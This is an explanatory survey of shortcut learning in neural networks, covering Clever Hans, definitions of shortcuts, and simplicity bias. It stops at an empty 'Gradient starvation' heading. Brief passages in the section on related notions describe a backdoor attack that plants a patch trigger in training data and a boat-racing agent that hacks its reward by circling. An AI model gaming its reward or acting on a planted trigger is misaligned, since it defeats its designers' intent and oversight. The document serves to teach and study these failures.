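# Shortcut learning: why neural networks fail outside their training data, and how to tell shortcuts from transferable procedures

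## Background: how a network can pass its test by the wrong rule

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system learns a rule that works well on data like its training data but fails under changes that leave the intended task intact. In a typical case, a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and relied heavily on that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups this and many similar failures under the name "shortcuts".

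### Training, loss and the held-out test

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values called weights. To train one to sort pictures, engineers collect training examples, each of which pairs an input x with a label y. Here x is a picture, which the network receives as a list of pixel brightnesses, and y is the right answer for that picture. A feature is any property of the input that might be relevant to the answer, such as the brightness of one pixel, the number of white pixels or the outline of an object. A decision rule is the mapping from inputs to answers. Every trained network implements one, even if nobody can put it into words.

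Training needs a measure of error. A loss function ℓ assigns a cost to each prediction, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Averaging the loss over the n training examples gives the empirical risk of a rule f:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Ordinary training searches for the rule with the lowest value of this average, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The network starts with random weights. At each step the training program takes a few examples, computes the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. (The 0-or-1 loss is flat almost everywhere and gives no direction to move in, so practitioners replace it with a smoother function during training.) The average depends only on the network's outputs and the labels, not on how the network arrived at those outputs. Two rules with the same outputs on all n examples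 therefore have the same empirical risk, even if one relies on the object in the picture and the other on the background.

A network could achieve a low error on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers hold back part of the data as a test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that the score on the test set estimates the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average loss over everything that the source of the data could produce. The estimate is sound if the test data played no part in building the model, if the test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and if there are enough of them.

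Those conditions don't cover data from other sources. Engineers usually make a test set by randomly splitting one collection, so the test pictures share every regularity of the training pictures, including the accidental ones. This is an in-distribution test, often called "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) in the literature. An out-of-distribution test uses data from a systematically different source, such as another hospital. The best models now correctly classify about 99.87% of the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. That figure is good evidence of how they perform on images like those in MNIST. Concluding that they can read digits in general requires further assumptions about how well the collection represents that task, and Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that researchers have to state and defend such assumptions case by case.

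### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the gap between the two kinds of test with a small experiment. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network had three fully connected layers, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters placed the objects so that position no longer matched class.

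At least three rules would have solved the training task. A network could classify objects by shape, as the designers intended and as people normally do. It could also count white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars, or use the object's position. The table shows how each rule would perform on three kinds of test picture.

| Rule | New pictures, same arrangement | Position made independent of class | Size made independent of class |
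|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| White-pixel count | Correct | Correct | Fails |
| Position | Correct | Chance | Correct |

The first column shows why an in-distribution test cannot distinguish the three rules. They give the same answer on every picture that follows the training arrangement, so their expected errors on the test are equal. A larger test set would only make the estimate of that shared error more precise.

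Moving the objects can show whether the network relies on position, but it can't distinguish a rule based on shape from one based on pixel count. If a star is as likely as a moon to appear in any corner, a position rule will be right half the time, while the other two rules will score as well as before. The network's drop to chance therefore suggests that it relied on position. If it had passed, shape and pixel count would both have remained possible, because passing a test rules out only the cues that the test changed. Deciding between them would have taken another test, with objects of random size.

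Outside toy problems, a dataset may be called out-of-distribution because it comes from a different source, even though the suspected cue still works in it. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined this for models that answer questions about a text. It found that the datasets researchers had been using as out-of-distribution tests differ vastly in how well they expose shortcuts, and that largely the same shortcuts work in the training and test datasets.

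The star-and-moon network made no mistake by the standard it was trained on. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that no network could have inferred the difference from them. People choose shape because of what they already know about objects. The position rule is not especially simple to state, because neither "top" nor "right" is enough to identify a star and the rule has to combine the two. Training still arrived at it because of what this network could extract easily, which depends partly on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every place in the picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

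The 2020 experiment used a network that was tiny even for its time, but researchers apply the same reasoning to current systems. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies it to robot controllers that receive a camera image and an instruction in words. In the training data, an irrelevant visual cue tends to appear with a particular task, so a controller can rely on the cue and largely ignore the instruction. In-distribution tests keep the training pairs of cue and task, while out-of-distribution tests cross them, so that the instruction names one task and the cue is associated with another. The study reports a shortcut rate, the percentage of all crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task associated with the cue. This is more informative than a success rate alone, because a robot can fail a crossed trial for other reasons, such as dropping the object. If it attempts the cue's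 task instead of the one it was given, the failure shows that it followed the cue.

### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in four sets, each inside the one before.

The outermost set contains all possible rules, most of them useless. For example, a rule that answers "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel is in this set but in none of the inner ones, because the moon pictures also contain white pixels.

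Some rules that fit the training data fit no other data. For example, a lookup table that stores each training picture with its label makes no errors on those pictures but has no basis for labeling a new one. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and the in-distribution test is meant to detect it.

The third set contains the rules that also pass the in-distribution test, including those based on shape, pixel count and position. These rules score high on standard benchmarks, the public tests researchers use to compare models.

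The fourth and innermost set is the intended solution, which also works on the relevant out-of-distribution tests. A shortcut is a rule in the third set but not the fourth.

Overfitting and shortcut learning are easy to confuse because both give good results at first and fail later. An overfitted rule fails on new data from the same source as the training data, so a held-out test set will reveal it. A shortcut passes that test and may keep passing as long as the data come from that source.

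The innermost set, which contains the intended rule, is much harder to define than the other two. We can tell whether a rule fits the training data or passes the in-distribution test by counting its errors. But which rule is intended depends on what the designers want, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that this is "in the eye of the beholder". Everyone agrees on the intended rule for stars and moons. For a complex task such as recognising pneumonia, nobody can write the intended rule down, which is why we use machine learning. Out-of-distribution tests can therefore only check particular consequences of the rule, a few at a time. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that there is also no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature.

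### Clever Hans

Psychologists had met the same problem more than a century earlier in a horse named Hans. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, had spent years teaching Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, read, tell the date and name musical notes, even for strangers when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate tricks and found none. That autumn the psychologist Carl Stumpf began a closer investigation and put his co-worker Oskar Pfungst in charge of the experiments. Pfungst published a book about them in German in 1907.

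Hans's questioners had always known the right answer, so the experimenters tested him with questioners who did not. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911, English translation) describes how they held up cards with numbers on them, sometimes so that nobody present could see the number. They alternated the two conditions so that tiredness or distraction in the horse could not explain a difference in the results. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 when the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the total. He got 3 of 31 right, against 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the problems knowing the answers.

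So Hans depended on something he got from the people around him. To find out which sense was involved, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 out of 35 when he could not. An earlier round with smaller blinders shows why a control that lets some of the cue through can be worse than no control. In 39 of its 108 trials, the experimenters could not be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of those. Anyone who counted these doubtful trials as "not seen" would have found him correct about half the time with his view supposedly blocked, and might well have concluded that sight was unimportant.

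Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten. After posing a problem, a questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst confirmed that these movements were the signal by making them on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, held still until the horse had tapped 14 times, and got 14 as the answer; 26 trials of this kind gave similar results. They showed that the cue controlled Hans's answer even when the cue was wrong, which is a stronger finding than that he failed without it.

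The case changed how people test animals. In a modern experiment, *Garrano Horses Perceive Letters of the Alphabet on a Touchscreen System*, the researchers turned the screen away from the experimenter and had a computer randomly choose which side each letter appeared on, so that she could not give the answer away. Some researchers want similar precautions in the study of AI. In *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell noted that AI systems beat people on many tests of humanlike abilities but still struggle in unhumanlike ways with real tasks that require those abilities. She suggested that the AI community's neglect of well-founded experimental protocols may be part of the reason, and recommended methods from research on babies and animals.

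Hans received bread, carrots or sugar for the right number of taps, whether he had done the sum or watched the questioner's head. Likewise, the loss in ordinary training depends on the network's answers, not on the rule it used to reach them. For any network that has passed its test, we still need to know how to tell which rule it has learned, and whether different training data or a different training objective could have prevented it from learning the wrong one.

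## What makes a rule a shortcut

Researchers use two main definitions of a shortcut. One is based on how a rule behaves on tests, the other on the features the rule uses. They give the same answer in simple cases such as stars and moons, but they require different information, and with either one, someone still has to decide what the task is.

### The behavioural and the statistical definition

Geirhos and colleagues use their nested sets to define a shortcut behaviourally, as a rule that passes in-distribution tests but fails the relevant out-of-distribution ones. We can apply this definition without looking inside the network or knowing which feature it relies on, but we have to choose the out-of-distribution tests, and we can't choose all of them. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that every correlation breaks down in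 some possible distribution, so requiring a rule to generalise everywhere would make all correlations spurious.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest three conditions for a good test. The data must differ systematically from the training data, the task must still have a well-defined answer (asking which object appears in white noise has none), and most current models must struggle. The last condition helps researchers decide what to work on, but it can't be part of the definition of a shortcut, because a rule would then stop being a shortcut as soon as better models came out.

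The statistical definition requires a list of the relevant distributions in advance. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, write it as a family:

ℱ = {p_ρ(y, z, x)}

Here x is the input, y is the label, z is the suspected shortcut feature, and ρ is a number that identifies one distribution in the family. The training data come from one member, p_tr, and the test data from another, p_te. The feature z is a shortcut if its relation to the label, p_ρ(z, y), changes from member to member. A stable feature s(x) has the same relation to the label in every member. In many standard tasks, s(x) also determines the label by itself, so that y = d(s(x)) for some function d. It is then a core feature, meaning that it defines the answer. In that case p_tr(y | x) = p_te(y | x), so the best rule for the training distribution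 ignores z and is also the best rule for every other member. A model takes the shortcut if its predictions depend on z anyway.

In one worked example, the label y is +1 or −1. A feature z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise, where ρ is 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing. The input contains z multiplied by 10, a core feature equal to y, and 298 columns of random noise. A rule that copies z is right 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in testing, while a rule that copies the core feature is always right in both.

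Puli and colleagues built this example, so everything in it is known. With real photographs, someone has to specify which distributions belong to the family, name the suspected feature and find a way to measure how much a model depends on it. The behavioural definition requires less, but it is also less informative. If a network fails on blurred photographs that people can still read, its rule counts as a shortcut even when nobody can identify the feature it used, and saying that it failed because it learned a shortcut is then close to circular. The definitions can also disagree in the other direction, because a network that gives the background a little weight, but too little to change any of its answers, depends on a shortcut feature and still passes every test.

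### Related notions

A model can both overfit and learn a shortcut, though the two fail on different tests. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples from their toy distribution. It classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. The model used z to classify the roughly 90% of training examples where z agreed with the label, and it fit the rest through their noise. On new data, it was right in about 90% of cases where z agreed with the label and about 30% of cases where z did not. A held-out set from the training distribution would therefore have given a score of about 84%, which would not have looked alarming.

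Memorisation means storing the answers to particular examples. Unlike a shortcut, it does not help with new examples, even of a familiar kind. Memorising is often harmless, and for facts such as the capitals of countries it is the intended solution. But it can be a shortcut when a test repeats what the learner has stored. Geirhos and colleagues describe a student who memorises a chapter on Hannibal and does well on a multiple-choice exam meant to test understanding.

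In statistics, a spurious correlation is a correlation without causation. In Bell and Wang's example, the tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the correlation is stable and useful for prediction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a correlation as spurious if it links the label to a feature that is not relevant to the task. The correlation is in the data, and it becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. It may come from the world, as when waterbirds mostly live near water, or from the way people collected the data, as when only the waterbird pictures have a photographer's signature.

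In causal research, a confounder is a common cause of two things. Steinmann and colleagues treat a bird's physical characteristics as a confounder because they determine both where it lives and whether we call it a waterbird. This is why the background of an image helps predict the label. Confusingly, many machine-learning papers call the background itself the confounder. Shortcuts can also arise without a common cause. If A causes B and B causes C, a rule that predicts C from A will work until something other than A changes B.

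Adversarial features are properties that an attacker can change to make a network fail. In one case, a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after researchers added faint noise that people cannot see. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) describes experiments by Ilyas and colleagues which suggest that such noise is meaningful, even though it looks random. Networks trained only on adversarial examples did well on new natural pictures, and networks did worse on natural pictures when the researchers removed the vulnerable features from the training set. These features therefore seem to predict the label in ordinary data and to fail when an attacker alters them without altering the object. For this reason, Geirhos and colleagues consider adversarial examples at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning.

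In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants the shortcut feature. Steinmann and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a small coloured patch to a few training pictures and labels them all "horse". The trained network works normally on ordinary pictures but classifies any picture containing the patch as "horse".

Reward hacking is earning reward in a way the designers did not want. Buckner describes a network that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. It steered in tight circles to collect bonus items that kept reappearing, which raised its score, and it never finished the race. This failure was already visible in the training environment because the score rewarded the wrong thing, whereas a network that takes a shortcut usually gives the answers its designers want until conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues nonetheless count reward hacking as shortcut learning, and the two are hard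 to separate for robots trained in simulation. A controller that adapts to quirks of its simulator can earn full reward there and then fail on a real robot. This is a shortcut, and it is also reward hacking if the designers would have objected to the controller's behaviour in the simulator.

### Who decides what the task is?

Each definition depends on a choice that the training data do not determine. Steinmann and colleagues show this by reversing their own example. If we used the same pictures to classify birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious.

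Researchers seldom say which criterion they are using. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and recorded each paper's reasons for calling a correlation bad. The table shows how many papers used each criterion and what would be wrong, by that criterion, with the pneumonia network that relied on a hospital's metal token. A paper could use more than one criterion.

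| Criterion | Papers | Fault in the pneumonia network |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 126 | It does worse on scans from other hospitals |
| Relevance | 104 | A metal token is not a sign of pneumonia |
| Harm | 80 | It could misdiagnose patients |
| Human-likeness | 53 | A physician would not diagnose this way |
| Causation | 12 | The token and the disease are not cause and effect |

The token is an easy case because it counts as a shortcut under all five criteria. The criteria give different answers in other cases, and even the most popular one is usually incomplete. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify the distributions to which a model should generalise. Some refer to "natural" shifts, but switching to pictures from another city and switching to pictures from another continent are both natural shifts, and a correlation may hold under only one of them.

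If the task is to name animals wherever they stand, using grass as evidence for a cow is a shortcut under both main definitions. Networks that rely on grass miss cows on beaches. But suppose a network only has to sort a fixed archive in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Under the definition based on a family, grass is not a shortcut feature if the family contains only this archive. Under Steinmann and colleagues' definition, it is still one if the task is to classify by the animal, because the background is then not a relevant feature.

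A network can reasonably use grass as a clue to which animal is in a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, though their recognition suffers much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. If a photograph is too blurred to settle what the animal is, the rule with the lowest expected error on the training distribution will use the background too. Relying on the background becomes a mistake when it overrides the evidence of an animal in plain view.

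Texture is harder to classify, because fur is part of the animal. Many networks of the late 2010s classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues do not call texture irrelevant, but they object that the networks treated it as the whole definition. Cats with elephant skin do not appear outside the laboratory, but line drawings and statues of cats do, and a rule that needs fur will fail on them. Texture is therefore a shortcut for a system that must recognise cats in any medium, though it may never fail for a wildlife camera. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) adds that networks learned to use shape when researchers trained them on images whose texture did not indicate the class. Their earlier reliance on texture reflected what their training had required, not an inability to use shape.

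The last case is a medical cue that doctors do not use but that holds in every hospital. It is a shortcut by the criterion of human-likeness. That seems wrong if doctors have overlooked a sign of the disease, and Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that in medicine we may want a system to improve on human performance. Buckner goes further, arguing that science would have little reason, apart from anthropocentrism, to reject predictive features merely because people can't perceive them.

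But a cue that holds in every hospital can still fail elsewhere. Suppose that staff everywhere use a portable scanner for the sickest patients, and that a network learns to recognise its images. The network will do well in all hospitals because it has learned which patients the staff already think are seriously ill. If a clinic uses it to screen people whom no doctor has examined, the cue will be gone. Testing in more hospitals would not reveal this problem. Someone has to consider how the clinic will use the network and include that use in the family of distributions.

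If "the task" means only the conditions in which people will use the system, a rule that never fails in use is not a shortcut. That definition may be enough for an engineer who can guarantee those conditions, but not for somebody who wants to know what the system can do. An owner who let Clever Hans face only questioners who knew the answer might never have noticed a problem, but Hans would still have been unable to add. Bell and Wang mention a proposal that developers and intended users, who have different interests, should each help to define the tests. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut would still depend on what people intend, but their choice would be on record. Once people have fixed the task and the range of conditions, whether a given rule fails within that range is an empirical question.

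### Morgan's Canon and the charge of a double standard

When a network passes its test and nobody has yet checked for shortcuts, we should never attribute to high-level abilities what "can be adequately explained by shortcut learning". Geirhos and colleagues adapted this rule from animal psychology, where Lloyd Morgan advised in 1903 against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it fairly.

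Geirhos and colleagues give the example of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint. The story is a colleague's recollection from the early 1990s, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence. The experimenters had assumed that an animal that performs as a person would must be using a person's method. Geirhos and colleagues argue that people make the same assumption when they suppose that a network that recognises objects must be using shape.

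Several philosophers and cognitive scientists object to the way researchers apply this kind of caution. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) rely on the distinction between performance, the score a system gets, and competence, its underlying ability. A student may pass by cheating, or may know the subject and fail from nerves. Psychologists consider both possibilities when they test people, but Millière and Rathkopf argue that with language models, researchers almost always consider only the first, so they explain successes away and take failures at face value. Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the related bias of measuring other creatures and machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives a possible example from grammar tests, where researchers may expect near-perfect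 scores from a model while dismissing people's errors as slips.

Experiments support the complaint. In one comparison, people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Firestone describes a similar result for images of patterned noise to which a network confidently gave labels such as "crossword puzzle". People who must choose from the network's own list of labels tend to agree with it more often than chance, although they would never use those labels if they could answer freely. These experiments involved models from before 2025, but the difficulty remains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model that hasn't been trained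 to answer in a test's required format may fail the test and still show the ability in the probabilities it assigns to different answers.

People also take shortcuts, but we judge them differently from neural networks when they do. Buckner describes players of the video game *Fallout 4* who spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues because each one earned a few points. We conclude that the game's designers should fix the scoring, not that the players failed to understand the game. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about probability. People often judge a combination of two events to be more likely than one of them alone, and psychologists infer from this that people use a different heuristic in certain contexts, not that they cannot reason about probability.

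Defenders of the Canon can reply that it is less demanding than its critics fear, because it applies only where a shortcut adequately explains the result. If a network still succeeds after an experimenter has disrupted the suspected cue, that shortcut no longer explains its success, and Geirhos and colleagues say explicitly that networks can acquire high-level abilities. Buckner still lists the Canon among the correctives that the study of machines should adopt, together with Hume's dictum, the principle that the same behaviour in people and animals calls for the same explanation.

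If we can blame any failure on the test, no result can count against an ability. A dispute over letter puzzles shows this risk. Language models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had reported the original success, answered that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly. This defence is plausible, but people have to keep track of positions too. Testing it requires an experiment with the same analogy but no counting. Similarly, testing whether a model used a shortcut requires removing the cue without changing the task.

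Machines can still do worse than people on a fair test. In Firestone's example, people find it trivial to judge whether two abstract shapes are the same, but nine convolutional networks scored at or near chance even after training on the task. The same networks easily learned to tell whether one shape was inside another. Firestone took this as a sign of a deep difference between people and networks. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, then reported that, contrary to earlier suggestions, networks might not need feedback connections for visual reasoning tasks. The failure is good evidence about the nine networks tested, but weaker evidence about what convolutional networks in general can learn.

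The objection does rule out using the Canon to call a rule a shortcut just because people would not use it. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. A network can add if its method works for any numbers, even if the method is unfamiliar. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, which are the clearest examples we have, but they treat them as a guide to what to look for, not as a requirement.

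A large network may also contain both a shortcut and an ability, although the Canon can lead us to choose between them. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), language models combine general mechanisms with shallow heuristics and often reach the right answer only when the two work together. These parts can be partly separated. When Merullo and colleagues removed certain components, the models largely lost the ability to recite text word for word but kept most of their logical reasoning. Evidence that such a model used a shortcut on one question therefore doesn't show whether it will use one on the next.

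## Why training favours the easier feature

When two rules have the same loss on the training data, as with the stars and moons, other aspects of training determine which one a network learns. But networks also learn shortcuts when the core feature would have given a lower loss, which is harder to explain.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature, regardless of its predictivity. The researchers built artificial data in which they could set the two independently.

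Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. "Core" only means the more predictive of the two. The generator draws each number from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on μ when y is +1 and on −μ when y is −1. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its number has the same sign as the label. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

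The network never sees these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random unit vectors, and α_s and α_c are the amplifications. A larger α makes a feature vary over a wider range, much as if the input contained many copies of it. The other way to change availability is nesting, in which the generator passes a feature through one or more layers of a random network before adding it to the input. The input still contains the information, but the trained network has to undo those layers to recover it.

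The two features are correlated within each class, so even the best possible classifier uses both. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and the correlation used in the experiments, it gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how far a network departs from that classifier. They feed it n = 900 inputs that evenly cover the possible combinations of z_s and z_c, code each decision ŷ as 0 or 1, and calculate

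reliance = (2/n) ( |Σ ŷᵢ sign(z_s,i)| − |Σ ŷᵢ sign(z_c,i)| )

A network's reliance is +1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core feature. Its shortcut bias is its reliance minus the best classifier's reliance.

The standard network had eight layers and trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, it relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it could even favour the less predictive feature. For example, it was biased towards a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 over a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much. Deeper networks were more biased on the same data. Linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, were relatively unbiased, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create a bias. Networks also favoured a feature in plain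 form over a deeply nested one.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in pictures. They drew the shortcut as a coloured circle and the core feature as a coloured square, then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network. The network relied too much on the circle when it covered four times as many pixels as the square, even if the circle's colour was less predictive. This may help to explain why backgrounds, and perhaps textures, so often become shortcuts. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, accuracy on pictures with mismatched backgrounds improved when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background. None of these changes altered how often the background matched the label, so predictivity alone can't explain the improvement.

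### What the kernel analysis proves

Hermann and colleagues explained these results using the neural tangent kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes a network's output on input x. In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays fixed during training, so we can calculate what the network will learn. The calculation breaks the network's output into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ. Under squared-error loss, the remaining error on each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. Training therefore fits patterns with large eigenvalues first.

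Hermann and colleagues calculated how sensitive the learned function is to a small rescaling of each feature. A linear network is equally sensitive to both, whatever their amplifications a₁ and a₂. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, the direction of the bias is the sign of

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂)

A positive sign means a bias toward the more available feature. If the features are equally predictive, the sign is positive whenever the amplifications differ. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, it becomes positive once the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's (1.28/1.04).

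The formula gives only the direction of the bias. The two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onward, so we cannot infer from the theorem whether an amplification of 1.24 would have a noticeable effect. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and very little variation within each class, and it replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. Hermann and colleagues proved shortcut bias only for this simplified case, though they call it inevitable in nonlinear networks.

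Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption of little variation and found a bias in linear networks too. In their model, the examples form clusters, and the shortcut matches the label in the largest ones. They proved that directions pointing toward larger clusters have larger eigenvalues if the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin, so training fits the shortcut first. They also calculated how much influence each direction keeps at the end of training. Suppose that cluster k contains a share π_k of the data, that its centre is at distance m_k from the origin, and that the centres lie at right angles to one another. The final weight on its direction then has the size

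|w_k| = π_k m_k / (V + π_k m_k²)

where V is the average variance within the clusters. If V is zero, π_k cancels out and the size of the cluster has no lasting effect. If V is 0.5 and m_k is 1, a cluster with 95% of the data gets a weight of 0.66, and one with 5% gets 0.09. The shortcut's early advantage therefore lasts only if the data are spread out, as real data usually are.

Lim and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Shortcut labels aligned better with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. This evidence is weaker than the theorems, because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at the trained network's predictions.

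### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be available because a simple rule is enough to use it. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that fits the data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, but four are needed if the classes alternate in five bands.

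In one experiment, researchers placed a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. Four image networks trained on these pairs classified them perfectly. The researchers then randomly replaced either the digits or the photographs in the test pictures. Replacing the digits reduced the networks to guessing, while replacing the photographs barely changed their outputs. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs weren't too difficult to learn from.

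These networks could ignore the photographs without losing accuracy as long as the digits were reliable. Shah and colleagues therefore made another dataset in which the simple feature could give the right answer only 95% of the time, while each of the complex features was enough for 100%. Small networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, and searching over learning rates and other training settings did not help. The same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple feature, so they were able to learn the complex features.

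Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved a more general version for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the features are independent within each class and that exactly one of them separates the classes with a single straight cut. Under some further technical conditions, a network trained to convergence will then use only that feature, no matter how many complex features could also separate the classes.

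Networks do learn a complex feature if the simple one isn't enough to predict the label. Du (2023), in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, again combined digits with photographs, but paired each digit with two kinds of photograph, and the photograph determined the label. In training, for example, the digit one appeared only with cars and cats. The network used the digit to narrow the choice to two labels and the photograph to choose between them. When Du put a one beside a dog, the network predicted "cat" 99% of the time. It had learned to tell animals from vehicles, but still chose between the two labels it had seen with that digit.

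Researchers do not agree on what "simple" means. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) lists several definitions besides the number of straight pieces. A function may count as simple if it varies slowly with the input, if a network with few parameters can learn it, or if a short program can compute it. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases. Still, we cannot directly infer from a measure of simplicity what a particular network will learn easily, as we saw with the position rule for stars and moons.

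Most of these experiments used small networks or image models from before 2025. Paren compared plain networks with transformers, the design behind current language models. The label depended on whether a hidden subset of the input's bits contained an odd number of ones. Paren made a feature less available by using more bits and less predictive by flipping some of its labels. The transformers handled noisy features better but had difficulty learning complex ones, even highly predictive ones with plenty of data. This suggests a stronger simplicity bias, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) reports that the outputs of the language models GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa depend on a small subset of their inputs.

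The way a network trains also affects the bias. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, networks classifying coloured digits learned colour before shape. Smaller batches of examples at each step reduced the shortcut bias, while random noise in the pictures increased it. The paper's theory also predicts that small batches help, but it assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the core feature and the shortcut. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that transformers have a lower simplicity bias when they train with SAM, an alternative to ordinary gradient descent.

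A bias toward simplicity can also protect a network from shortcuts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, plus N times the average number of extra bits the rule needs per label, where N is the number of examples. If the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per label, it gives the shorter total after 10,000 examples. With still more data, a complicated but unreliable cue may save enough bits to be worth learning too. Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with small watermarks that networks could use only by memorising many patterns. The networks switched features in the order the theory predicted.

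### Gradient starvation

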